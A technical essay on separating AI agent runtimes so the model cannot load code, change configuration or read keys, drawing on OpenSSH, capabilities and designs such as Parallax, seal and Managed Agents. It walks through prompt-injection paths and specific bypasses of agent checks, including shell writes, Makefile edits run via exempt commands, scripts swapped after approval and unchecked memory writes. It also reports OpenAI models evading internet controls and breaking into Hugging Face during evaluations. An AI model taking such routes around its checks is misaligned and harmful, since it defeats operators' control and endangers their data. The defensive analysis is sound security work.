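# Capability separation in AI agent runtimes: keeping the model away from code loading, management and keys

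## The parts of an agent runtime and the security ideas behind separating them

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that turns the model's output into actions. The model by itself produces only text. The software around it reads that text, carries out any request it contains, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces more text. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts his definition because it covers many products and is still exact about how they run. The runtime is all the software around the model (prompts, tool calls, execution, storage, configuration).

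Capability separation divides the runtime to prevent the part that the model drives from loading executable code, changing the runtime's configuration or reading secret keys, even if an attacker chooses every word the model produces. "Capability" here has its meaning from operating-system research, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits stated operations on it, rather than a model's level of skill.

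### One tool call, followed through

Suppose a software project has a bug tracker that anyone can write to. A maintainer sets up an agent that reads each new report, looks for the fault in the source code, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a person accepts or rejects. The agent runs as one process on the maintainer's machine, under the maintainer's account.

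Suppose the runtime receives a bug report that the program crashes when its settings file is empty. The harness acts first. It is the loop inside the runtime that calls the model, reads its output and passes on tool calls, and Pirch and colleagues write it out as a sixteen-line algorithm. The harness fetches the session's history and any stored notes that seem relevant, adds descriptions of the available tools and builds a system prompt from this material. It then appends the bug report and sends the whole list of messages to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that the runtime perform a named action with given arguments. Here the action is "read file" and the argument is the path of the settings parser. The harness parses the call, and the executor, which carries out approved tool calls, opens the file. The harness appends the file's contents to the message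 list and calls the model again. This cycle continues through the edit, the test run and the pull request until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

The control software can check a request before acting on it. Barke, Durak and colleagues describe such an exchange step by step on PL Perspectives, the blog of a programming-languages research community. In their fourth step, the control software looks up the requested tool in a list of allowed tools before it calls anything. They list loading tools as a separate operation from calling them. This distinction matters because loading a tool adds to the actions that a call can pick from.

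The loader selects, verifies and starts executable code, mostly before the first bug report arrives. It starts tool servers and plugins. A plugin is third-party executable code added to a runtime, while a skill is a package of written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts attached. The configuration records which tools exist, which of them need a person's approval and which directories the agent may touch. A management interface is any file, port or call through which someone can change the configuration, the permissions, the lifecycle or the logs. The secrets the bug-report agent needs are a key for the model provider, a token for opening pull requests and, if the project signs its commits, a private signing key.

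An ordinary agent does not separate these parts. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a widely used always-on assistant, as a single background program that hosts the model core, skill loader, plugin loader, memory, tool executor and configuration, with plugins running in the same process. The operating system grants or refuses file access based only on the account the program runs under. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission a program has because of its account, without presenting anything for the particular request. Any code running under the maintainer's account, including any shell command the executor starts, can therefore reach the token for pull requests, the plugin directory and the list of allowed tools.

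A check inside such a process guards one route and leaves others open. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the shell tool could complete a file write that the file tool had refused, because the access checks were in the individual tools. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-style assistants, and in all four the code that enforced file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. When Niu and colleagues gave agents malicious plugins, the attacks succeeded every time on every platform that lacked added hardening, with all five models tested. This is expected because a plugin running inside the process does not need the model to cooperate.

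Li and colleagues also looked for agent counterparts to 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged 11 equivalent and 65 missing. Most of those verdicts rest on documentation and source code, but the team tested 25 by experiment and had to change only two. They acknowledge that approval prompts and host sandboxes impose outside limits on what an agent can do, but within those limits there is still only one level of privilege.

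### Why these designs assume an attacker controls the model's output

Prompt injection is an attack in which text the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The bug-report agent is designed to read reports from the public, so a stranger can file a plausible report whose last paragraph tells the agent to copy the maintainer's access token into the pull request. The model receives the system prompt, the maintainer's instructions, the report and the source files as one stretch of text and, according to Li and colleagues, cannot tell them apart.

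Pirch and colleagues note that only the model applies a rule written into the system prompt, so later text can override it. Li and colleagues compare prompt rules with the classical criteria for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access in a secure system. A reference monitor must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and open to verification, and prompt rules meet none of these criteria.

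Better training lowers the odds that an attack succeeds. Across fifteen pairings of platform and model, Niu and colleagues measured overall attack success between 20% and 70%, and the strongest model they tried, Claude Opus 4.6, stayed near 22% on every platform. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can keep submitting reports to a public tracker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *n* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 20% per attempt, ten reports give an 89% chance. Even at 1%, three hundred reports give 95%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a designer would rather not let the safety of a signing key depend on *p*.

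The designs therefore assume the worst case, that an attacker writes the language model's output. They separate out the model component, which is the part of the runtime whose behaviour that output determines. The assumption is deliberately too pessimistic for normal operation, but it means the security argument still holds if the model is changed.

Assuming the worst about a model's output also covers cases with no attacker. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, models in its internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards for those tests, so the episode doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary deployments. But it shows that unwanted output can come from a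 model pursuing its assigned task as well as from a stranger's text. A boundary that assumes the worst about the output doesn't need to tell the two apart.

### Four older ideas

Computer scientists worked out most of what these designs use between 1966 and 2003, for programs that had nothing to do with language models.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for protection mechanisms. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake, reduces interactions among privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. The bug-report agent has far more privilege than it needs, because proposing a patch requires only reading reports, editing one copy of the source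 tree and submitting a change, while the maintainer's account can do vastly more. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extended it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Agent runtimes tend to check too little at those stages. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, and all three accepted a forged transcript entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a saved session.

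The principle of least privilege limits how much authority a program should get but doesn't specify what form that authority should take. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT had proposed one form in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical supervisor, the core program of a computer that many users share. The textbook chapter *Early Capability Architectures* credits their design with introducing the word "capability". In the design, each running process has a list. Each entry names one object, such as a block of memory, and states whether the process may read, write or execute it. The supervisor keeps the list, and the process refers to an entry only by its position, as in "read from number 4". The process cannot write entries itself, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder could define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket".

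In the 1966 design, a process could also create a subordinate process with an empty capability list, then copy in whichever of its own capabilities it chose. An agent runtime normally works the other way round, because a new process on an ordinary machine starts with access to everything its account can reach, and someone has to remove access. Dennis and Van Horn also allowed protected procedures. A caller with a capability to enter such a procedure could run it, but the procedure used its creator's capability list instead of the caller's. The caller got the result but no access to the objects used to produce it. A credential broker, which holds secrets and uses them for an agent without revealing them, has the same structure, and so does a signing service, which holds a private key and returns only signatures.

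Hardy's short 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes what can go wrong without capabilities. It tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, a system directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

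Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who invoked it and the licence. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but they soon found that some programs needed more than two and that resources other than files had the same problem. By then, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. Under a capability system, the user would pass the compiler a capability to the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability to pass for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access-control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition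 of when a program is free of confused deputy attacks.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone induces to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The bug-report agent closely fits this description, since a stranger supplies a file path in a report and the executor opens it with the maintainer's authority. Capabilities help here, though less than they helped Hardy's compiler, which already distinguished the debugging output from its other output and lacked only a way to indicate which was which. A model with one capability to read the maintainer's private notes and another to post a public pull request can follow instructions in a bug report to use both in turn. Each request is valid, but together they can make the notes public. The dependable protection is to keep one of the two capabilities away from the model component altogether, which requires splitting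 the program.

The standard example of such a split is OpenSSH, the free software for secure remote login. Its server needs superuser rights throughout a session, and it also parses whatever an unknown machine sends it. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided it into a small privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and sees only an empty, read-only directory as its file system. It requests privileged operations from the monitor over a socket. The monitor checks each request against a table of what is valid at that stage of the login, and shuts down if a request is invalid. Agent designers have most reason to copy how this design handles the server's private key. The child needs a signature to prove the server's identity to the client,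 so it can ask the monitor to sign but cannot request the key itself. It can ask for only one signature before login.

Privilege separation let three quarters of OpenSSH's own code run without privilege, or two thirds counting the libraries. Provos and colleagues examined five known security holes and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. One was in a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH itself could have found it. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 without it. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

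Agent designs such as Parallax use the same split, with the model on the unprivileged side, but OpenSSH was an easier case for two reasons. First, a login follows a fixed protocol, so the monitor can allow only the few requests that are legitimate at each step, whereas nobody can specify in advance the order in which an agent fixing a bug will need to read, edit and test. Second, once a user has logged in, the child process receives all of that user's rights, which is fine when the user is the person at the other end. When an agent runs on a maintainer's laptop, the maintainer's rights are what need protecting from it.

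### The property, stated as reachability

One can now say what separation is supposed to achieve. Draw each component as a node, and draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the first can cause an effect in the second. The requirement is that no path along the arrows, however long, leads from the model component to any of three operations: loading code into the runtime, managing the runtime, and reading a key. If *R*(*m*) is the set of nodes that one can reach from the model component *m*, then

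*R*(*m*) ∩ {load code, manage, read key} = ∅.

The arrows out of a node show what a component can do directly. Its authority is everything in *R*(*m*), the set of effects it can cause directly or through other components. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point by asking whether there is any way that an imaginary user, O'Hara, could access file X. To answer that, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on.

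Four nodes are enough to show why the path matters more than the arrow. Suppose the bug-report agent once had a tool called "install plugin", an arrow straight from the model component to the loader. The maintainer removes the tool. The agent can still write files, since that is its job, and the runtime loads whatever it finds in its plugin directory each time it starts:

```
model component  →  executor  →  file in plugin directory  →  loader
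```

The model component requests a file write, and the executor performs it. When the maintainer restarts the agent the next morning, the loader runs the file as code with the full authority of the maintainer's account. Each step is an ordinary operation, and a log of tool calls would show one file write and no installation.

A designer can cut the path from the model to running code in three places. Cutting between the model component and the executor leaves no agent. Cutting between the executor and the file means forbidding writes to the plugin directory, through the shell as well as the file tool, and the products that Li and colleagues tested fell short there. Cutting between the file and the loader means that the loader accepts only code approved by someone outside the model's reach. This last cut looks the most robust of the three for this path, because it places the check at the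 one point where a file turns into running code. It does not stop other programs on the machine from picking up files and acting on them, a type of failure that has affected several real products. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security firm Pillar Security, wrote in SC Media that his researchers had presented seven case studies of escapes from coding tools' sandboxes, in which restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside. He concludes that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. A security vendor has an interest in a broad boundary, but the graph supports the same conclusion.

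Whether a design meets the requirement depends on how the nodes are drawn. If a signing service is a single node, a model component that may request signatures can reach it, and the requirement seems to fail. The solution, as in Provos and colleagues' monitor, is to treat signing and handing over the key as separate operations. Each gets its own node, and only the signing node has an incoming arrow. Running tests raises a similar difficulty, because the bug-report agent has to execute code that the model has just written to tell whether the patch works. This meets the requirement if the tests run in a confined process with few arrows of its own, and the forbidden node is defined as loading code that runs with the runtime's authority.

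The graph should also include people. If the runtime updates itself from the same repository to which the agent proposes changes, a path runs from the model component through the pull request, the maintainer's approval and the update to the loader, and only the maintainer's review of the patch can block it. When an arrow is absent only because a program or person checks what passes, that check becomes part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. A claim of separation therefore depends on a complete list of arrows, and one overlooked start-up script can invalidate it.

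The requirement also doesn't cover what the model component is still allowed to reach. An attacker who controls the bug-report agent's model can have it propose a patch under the maintainer's name that passes the tests but contains a subtle vulnerability. This attack doesn't need access to the loader, the configuration or the key, and only whoever reviews the pull request can stop the patch from reaching the project's users.

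## Putting the model and the executor in separate processes

Whether the model component can reach the loader, the configuration or the keys depends first on what else runs in its process. Agent products use three broad layouts, and the same attacker gains something different from each.

In the simplest layout, as in OpenClaw, one process does everything, and an attacker with access to the shell tool can reach whatever the user's account can. That usually includes the harness's program files, so a shell command can rewrite the harness's checks as well as bypass them.

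A second layout puts the same harness and tools together inside a container, an isolated environment with its own file system. The attacker can't reach the rest of the machine but gets everything in the container, which has to hold whatever the agent needs for its work. Anthropic first ran its hosted Claude agents this way. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. With those tokens, an attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

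The third layout runs the loop that calls the model in one process and the executor in another, much as OpenSSH separates its network-facing child from the monitor. An attacker who controls the model's process can send any request to the executor, but the loader, configuration and keys are on the executor's side, and the executor's own code decides how to handle each request. How much the attacker gains depends on which requests the executor accepts and whether the message channel is the only way out of the model's process.

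### Parallax: a restricted loop and a privileged engine

Of the agent designs discussed here, Parallax follows OpenSSH most closely. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) requires that the part of a system that reasons about actions be structurally unable to execute them. The implementation, OpenParallax, is a single 80-megabyte program for a person's own computer that starts copies of itself in three roles. A process manager handles restarts and starts the engine, which starts the agent process. The agent process holds the conversation, calls the model provider and reads the model's replies. It cannot carry out a tool call itself because all the executors run in the engine, which has full access to the machine.

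Each time the engine starts the agent process, it generates a random token and passes it to the process in an environment variable. The agent process must present this token when it connects, which keeps other programs on the machine from posing as the agent (OpenParallax, *Cryptographic Foundations*). On Linux, the agent process also gives up most of its own rights through Landlock, a kernel feature that lets any process restrict itself, even one without special privileges (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). On a recent kernel, the process can then only read the workspace and connect to the model provider and the engine. It cannot start other programs (OpenParallax, *Structural Isolation*).

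The two processes communicate over gRPC, a system that lets programs call each other using message types defined in advance. OpenParallax's *gRPC API Reference* defines seven types that the agent process can send. If the bug-report agent's model outputs a request to edit the settings parser, the agent process sends a proposal with an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, then waits.

OpenParallax's *Engine Internals* lists seventeen steps between the proposal and the reply. The engine first parses the arguments and computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the action changes). It applies fixed rules that protect its own files, logs the proposal and passes it to a set of checks called Shield. If Shield allows the action, the engine recomputes the hash to confirm that the request hasn't changed, saves a snapshot of the workspace and checks whether the action would send sensitive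 data somewhere it shouldn't go. An executor edits the file only after these steps. The engine then logs the outcome and returns the result to the agent process, which passes it to the model.

Shield has four tiers. Written rules about action types and file paths settle the easy cases. Next, a pattern matcher and a small trained classifier scan the request, and either can block it. Harder cases go to a second language model, which receives only the action and its arguments. The last tier asks the user, and no reply within five minutes counts as a refusal. An error at any tier also blocks the action.

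One message type seems to bypass these checks. When a conversation grows too long, the agent process condenses it and sends the engine facts worth keeping, which the engine appends to a memory file. OpenParallax lists a Shield evaluation for the ordinary tool that writes to memory, but none for this message. The text doesn't run as code, but an attacker who had taken over the agent process could leave instructions in the file for a later session to read.

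### What the start-up probes establish

A misconfigured sandbox looks the same from outside as a working one, so Fokou's design tests the sandbox at every launch. Before the first model call, the agent process tries four things that should fail: writing a file on the host, reading a known host file, connecting to an unauthorized address, and reaching the engine through `/proc`, the directory where Linux exposes running processes. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

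The software's documentation describes a weaker test. OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification* lists three Linux probes, for reading, writing and starting a program, and notes that Linux has no network probe yet. It lists no `/proc` probe for any platform. On Windows, only the program-starting probe runs, because the Windows mechanism restricts neither files nor network connections. Skipped probes don't count against the result, so by the published formula, a Windows agent process that can read every file in the user's account gets the status "sandboxed".

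The Linux reading probe is also a weaker test of the sandbox than it appears. It tries to open `/etc/shadow`, the file of password hashes, which ordinary accounts normally cannot read. If the agent runs under such an account, the attempt fails with or without a sandbox. A more informative probe would try a file that the account can read but the sandbox should hide, such as a document in the user's home directory. The writing probe avoids this problem because any account can normally write to `/tmp`.

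OpenParallax gives conflicting accounts of what happens when the sandbox check fails. The gRPC reference says the engine terminates the agent process. OpenParallax's *Sandbox* says that sandboxing never stops the agent from starting, and that the agent runs without isolation if the kernel lacks the mechanism. These accounts are hard to reconcile because the probes should catch a missing mechanism. Anyone relying on Parallax should check the individual probe results and use Linux kernel 6.7 or later, since Landlock cannot restrict network connections on earlier versions.

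These gaps do not help an attacker who controls only the model's text, because the agent process can do little with that text except put it in a message to the engine. The sandbox matters if a bug in the loop, perhaps in the code that parses the model's replies, lets the attacker use that text to take over the process.

### Who enforces the list of loaded tools?

Parallax also limits which tools the model can use at a given moment. The model starts each turn with one tool, `load_tools`, which it calls with the names of tool groups, such as "files" or "shell", to receive their definitions. Fokou argues that tools outside the loaded groups cannot be called "regardless of what the agent attempts", so a task that loads no tools leaves an attacker nothing to exploit. In the paper, the agent process handles `load_tools` itself, without involving Shield.

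That puts the limit inside the process that the design treats as hostile. An attacker who controls the model's output doesn't need to break the limit, since the model can request the shell group and then use the shell. An attacker who has taken over the agent process can skip the request and write any tool name into a proposal. Protection then depends on whether the engine refuses a proposal for a tool that nobody loaded.

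The current software is better placed than the version in the paper to refuse a call to a tool it has not supplied. Requests for tool groups now go to the engine, which sends back the definitions and so could keep a record of them. But none of the seventeen documented steps checks the proposed tool against such a record, and the registry that dispatches actions rejects only action types for which it has no executor. The code may contain a check that the documentation omits. As documented, though, `load_tools` mainly keeps the model's prompt short, which is also the benefit given in OpenParallax's *Tools*. Shield evaluates the call either way, so without such a check the system loses one layer of protection.

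Off-the-record mode, in which a session may only read, raises the same doubt. According to the tools guide, the agent cannot write because the write tools are missing from its list, but OpenParallax's *Action Types* describes actions other than reading as blocked. Leaving tools off the list constrains the agent's loop only while it works as designed, so if an attacker takes over the loop, the engine must reject the forbidden actions to stop them.

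A tester could settle both questions by connecting to the engine with a valid token, proposing a harmless shell command with no group loaded, and seeing whether it runs. Even if the engine refused, the model could load the group first. Tool groups restrict an attacker who writes the model's output only if someone other than the model chooses the groups for a task and the engine holds the list. Parallax gets closer to this with sub-agents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a job. They receive a fixed set of tools when they start and have no `load_tools`. But the main agent picks the groups, and an attacker may be writing its output too.

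### WebAssembly, where the component starts with nothing

Landlock takes rights away from a process, so the process keeps any right that nobody thought to remove. WebAssembly instead gives a program no access to the system unless the host program running it supplies that access. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format first used to run compiled programs in web browsers. A program in this format has its own memory and no instruction for opening a file or calling the operating system. To do anything besides compute, it must call functions that it has declared as imports, which the host supplies when it loads the program. If the host doesn't supply a declared import, the program doesn't start.

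The import list contains every path out of the component, so a reviewer checking what the component can reach can read the list instead of searching the machine for forgotten paths.

Seal's *Agent runtime* describes a design in which the whole agent loop is a WebAssembly component. The component imports no part of WASI, a standard set of interfaces that many such programs use to access files, network connections and clocks. It has four imports: one for talking to the language model, one for tools, one for storing session data and one for messages to the user. It exports two functions, one to set up a session and one to handle a message.

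When the model requests a file, the loop calls the file-reading function in the tools import with a path. The host, a background program running natively, checks the path against a manifest of what the user has allowed, then reads the file, prompts the user or refuses. The host starts each command in a second enclosure, an operating-system sandbox that exposes only the paths and network hosts declared in the manifest. If the bug-report agent ran on seal, the loop would run in the first enclosure and the project's tests in the second.

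The imports are the capabilities in the sense used since Dennis and Van Horn, because the component can't forge an import that the host did not link. The documentation instead uses "capability check" for the comparison with the manifest. A path is only a name, and the host opens it with its own authority. If the manifest is too permissive or the host resolves a path incorrectly, the host could become a confused deputy.

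seal also differs from Parallax in how the loop reaches the model. Parallax's agent process connects to the model provider itself, so it needs some way to use the provider's key. In seal, the host makes that call, and the component needs neither the key nor a network connection. The cost is a different trusted computing base. An operating-system kernel separates Parallax's two processes, while in seal the WebAssembly host also runs the permission checks. An attacker who found a flaw in how that host confines a component would land inside the privileged program. A designer could reduce this risk by giving the component a restricted process of its own.

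So far seal encloses only the loop this way. Its developers plan to run external tool servers in the same kind of enclosure later.

### Binding an approval to the bytes that run

Even in a separate process, an executor can perform a different action from the one that a check approved. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) focuses on the step between approval and execution. Four roles stand between the agent and the operating system. A planner drafts actions. A policy gate allows each one, denies it or asks a person, and no reply counts as a refusal. A privileged executor runs what the gate has approved, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. Jing takes this design from separation of duties, the old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction.

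The planner can submit a shell command or a structured intent, which is a record containing an operation from a fixed list, absolute file paths and typed arguments. With a structured intent, the gate does not have to predict how a shell will interpret a string. That prediction is hard, and attackers exploit this by disguising a path with variables, shortened file names or links.

Suppose the bug-report agent writes a clean-up script and asks to run it. The gate inspects and approves the script, but before the executor starts it, the agent uses its ordinary file-editing permission to replace the contents. The approval still refers to the right request, but the script now does something else. Jing's first implementation had this vulnerability because it verified a digest of the intent, not of the script, and in live tests some swapped scripts deleted a decoy file. Now the gate records a digest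 of the script's exact bytes, and both the gate and the executor recompute it before the script runs.

Each approval also works only once. In an earlier version, an attacker could reuse an approval and turn one permitted deletion into several. The executor itself now records each approval as used, because a separate clean-up step could fail and leave the approval valid.

Parallax has a similar hash check, but it covers less. According to OpenParallax's *Action Validation*, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. For the command `python cleanup.py`, it hashes the text of the command but not the contents of the script. If the agent changed the script after Shield approved the command, the hash would still match.

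Jing's digest covers the script but not other files that the script loads while running. The script could also be changed after the digest is computed but before it starts, so the safest executor would make a private copy, check that copy and run it. The method also depends on the agent being unable to change the gate, the policy or the log. Jing relies on an operating-system sandbox for this, and adding the sandbox accounted for a large part of the reduction in successful attacks in the paper's benchmark.

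### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic moved its harness out of the container partly to make sessions more reliable and easier to debug. When the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers couldn't easily debug a stuck session because the container often held user data. Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for long-running agents, now has three parts that Anthropic can replace independently. The session is a log of everything that happened, the harness calls Claude and routes its requests, and the sandbox is where commands run and files change. The harness sends the sandbox a name and an input and gets back a string. If the sandbox fails, the harness receives an error and Claude can request a new one.

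Parallax confines the loop and gives the executor full access, whereas Anthropic runs commands in a sandbox and keeps the loop outside it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says the purpose is to keep the sandbox far away from the customer's credentials. An attacker who controls Claude's output can run any code in the sandbox, so the protection depends on keeping the credentials out of it.

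Anthropic considered giving each token narrower permissions, but noted that this relies on assumptions about what Claude can't do with a limited token, which weaken as models improve. It instead kept the tokens where generated code couldn't reach them. For custom tools, the service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The customer's access tokens for outside services are stored in a vault. Claude's tool call goes to a proxy with a session token, and the proxy fetches the matching access token from the vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the access token, so even a bug that exposed the harness's memory would not reveal it. An attacker who took over the harness could presumably still make calls through the proxy until the session ended.

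Anthropic handles source-code repositories differently. When a sandbox starts, the service uses the repository's access token to copy the code in, then configures the local settings of Git, the version-control program, to use the token when connecting to the server. Claude can then push and pull changes without handling the token. But Git commonly stores a token configured this way as plain text in a file inside the repository, where any command in the sandbox could read it, which would contradict the stated aim of keeping tokens unreachable from the sandbox. The local settings could instead point to a proxy that adds the token outside the sandbox, but Anthropic doesn't specify which arrangement it uses.

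### Separating plans from data

Two other well-known designs also divide a language-model system in two and may be confused with this one. Simon Willison sketched the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues later developed it into a full system called CaMeL. According to Jing, a privileged model handles only trusted instructions while a quarantined model handles untrusted data, and CaMeL adds a custom interpreter that enforces capability-based policies.

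Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarize the newest bug report and send the summary to a colleague. The privileged model receives the request and writes a plan to fetch the report, summarize it and send the summary to that colleague. The quarantined model reads the report and returns a summary, but it has no tools. If the report contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to a stranger, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but it can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

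The dual-LLM split protects the choice of actions from text written by outsiders. Process separation doesn't protect that choice, but it limits what can happen after a bad one. With Parallax alone, an injected instruction can still determine which permitted calls the model proposes. With the dual-LLM pattern alone, a safe plan depends on the privileged model, and the loader and keys don't have to be in a different process from the program that carries out the plan. If the privileged model produced harmful plans, as OpenAI's models did while trying to solve their evaluations, quarantining the data would not help. CaMeL's interpreter could still block the harmful plans that its policies covered.

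The bug-report agent also shows why the dual-LLM pattern isn't always an option. The maintainer only tells the agent to fix whatever the report describes, so the agent has to read the report before it can decide which files to open and what to change. Most of the plan therefore depends on untrusted text. A designer could divide the work into fixed stages with narrow outputs, but the stage that writes the patch would still need to act on what the stranger wrote. When the steps of a task are clear from the user's request, the dual-LLM pattern combines well with process separation, and the interpreter sends its calls to an executor in another process.

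### Misuse of permitted calls

An attacker who can't leave the channel can still send requests that the other side accepts. Fokou quotes Microsoft's AI Red Team, which observed that a system can work as designed and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, for example because its permissions were too broad. The damage can't exceed what the permitted calls can do, but this limit helps only if those calls can do little, and a single permitted call can greatly increase the possible damage.

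In Parallax, for example, the engine saves time by exempting a list of common development commands, including `make` and `npm install`, from all four tiers of Shield. The exemption applies only to single commands without shell operators, and OpenParallax leaves out commands such as `rm` that take arbitrary paths. But `make` runs whatever instructions are in the project's Makefile, and the bug-report agent's job is to edit project files. The attacker needs one edit to the Makefile that gets past Shield, then a call to `make`, which Shield doesn't evaluate. OpenParallax describes the engine as unsandboxed and the shell tool as running commands on the host. If so, the new line in the Makefile runs with the maintainer's full authority and could copy the private signing key or change the engine's configuration without breaching the boundary between the two processes.

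Shield might catch the edit, but Fokou acknowledges that it evaluates the command that starts a script, not the script's contents. Removing `make` from Parallax's exempt list would not be enough, because an agent that fixes bugs has to run code it has just written, and no check can reliably predict what arbitrary code will do. The dependable remedy is to confine the commands as well as the loop, and the designs differ in whether they do this.

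| Design | Where the model loop runs | Where requested commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Parallax | Separate process, with kernel restrictions where the platform has them | On the host, started by the unsandboxed engine |
| seal | WebAssembly component with four imports | Operating-system sandbox with declared paths and network hosts |
| Jing's architecture | Agent that cannot write to the gate, policy or log | Operating-system sandbox that limits where they can write |
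| Managed Agents | Harness outside the container, without credentials | Replaceable container, apart from the credential vault |

Running every command in its own container can be too heavy for a developer's laptop. Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that containers and small virtual machines add start-up time, extra privileges and system images to maintain, while simple process wrappers give weak guarantees. They propose a lightweight Linux sandbox for the shell commands, downloaded scripts and tool plugins that agents run. If the shell tool ran in a similar sandbox whose rules didn't grant access to the signing key, the edited Makefile could damage the working copy but couldn't read the key.

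The reply about bounded damage is most convincing for credentials. An attacker who steals a token can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it, whereas one who can only ask Anthropic's proxy to make calls has to work through a session that the operator can log and end. The attacker may still do harm before the session ends, since a single call can publish private data.

Parallax labels data by sensitivity to catch calls that do harm only in combination. Once an agent has read a file that the policy marks as critical, the engine blocks it from sending email for the rest of the session. This works without analyzing the agent's intentions, but only if someone has written a rule that identifies the file as sensitive.

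The remaining calls are right in one situation and wrong in another. Parallax's second language model decides many of these without seeing the conversation, which prevents an attacker from influencing it that way, but this also hides the user's request from it. All three attacks that got through Parallax's default settings in Fokou's tests were ambiguous actions that this model misjudged, including a web request to a plausible-looking address. Giving it the conversation would help it recognize unwanted actions but would also expose it to the text that had misled the first model. A designer can partly avoid this dilemma by replacing general tools with specific ones. The bug-report agent doesn't need a tool that sends arbitrary web requests if it has one that takes a patch and a title and opens a pull request in one fixed repository.

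## Controlling which code the runtime loads

A narrow tool, such as one that only opens pull requests in a fixed repository, is code that someone has to install. An attacker who can influence that installation has little reason to attack the process boundary, because a plugin on the privileged side doesn't have to pass the executor's checks.

### How executable code gets in

Executable code reaches a runtime by several routes, which differ in who chooses the code and what authority it runs with.

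| Route | Who chooses the code | Authority it runs with |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin | The user at installation, then the plugin's author or the marketplace at each update | The runtime's process or the user's account |
| Tool server started from configuration | Whoever can write the configuration | Usually the user's account, as a child process of the agent |
| Script inside a skill | The skill's author, while the model decides when to run it | The executor's shell |
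| Package install | Often the model, which names the package | The shell, then any program that imports the package |
| Start-up hook | A plugin's author, or whoever can write the settings file that registers the hook | Usually the user's account |
| Dynamic import | Whoever can write to a directory that the program searches for modules | The importing process |

Users explicitly approve only a small part of this code. Red Hat (2026) points out in guidance on Claude Code plugins that every component of a plugin gets all of the user's permissions and that trust passes from one component to the next. A skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script reaches a tool server, although the user approved only the installation.

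Tool servers have the same problem. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentBound* that many MCP servers run as child processes of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. In their example, a server is described as querying Google Maps, but its code builds a different internet address from lists of character codes and sends the requests there. The tool descriptions that the model receives don't reveal this.

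The model has the most influence over package installs. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, observes that coding agents can install dependencies without a person intervening each time. If the bug-report agent decides that a fix needs a new library, it chooses the package name itself, and many package managers run a package's own scripts during installation. An attacker may therefore be able to run code just by planting a package name in a bug report.

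Some ordinary programs also load code as a side effect. Git, for example, can run hooks, filters and external comparison programs named in its configuration. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, warns that a model that can choose any Git arguments can therefore indirectly choose code to run, even if a wrapper blocks the obvious options. Zhang's runtime instead gives the model a fixed set of typed Git operations. It turns off hooks and external comparison programs, and does not proceed if the active configuration selects an external filter or helper. Zhang acknowledges that an interpreter with separate permission to run could still start Git with the user's full rights.

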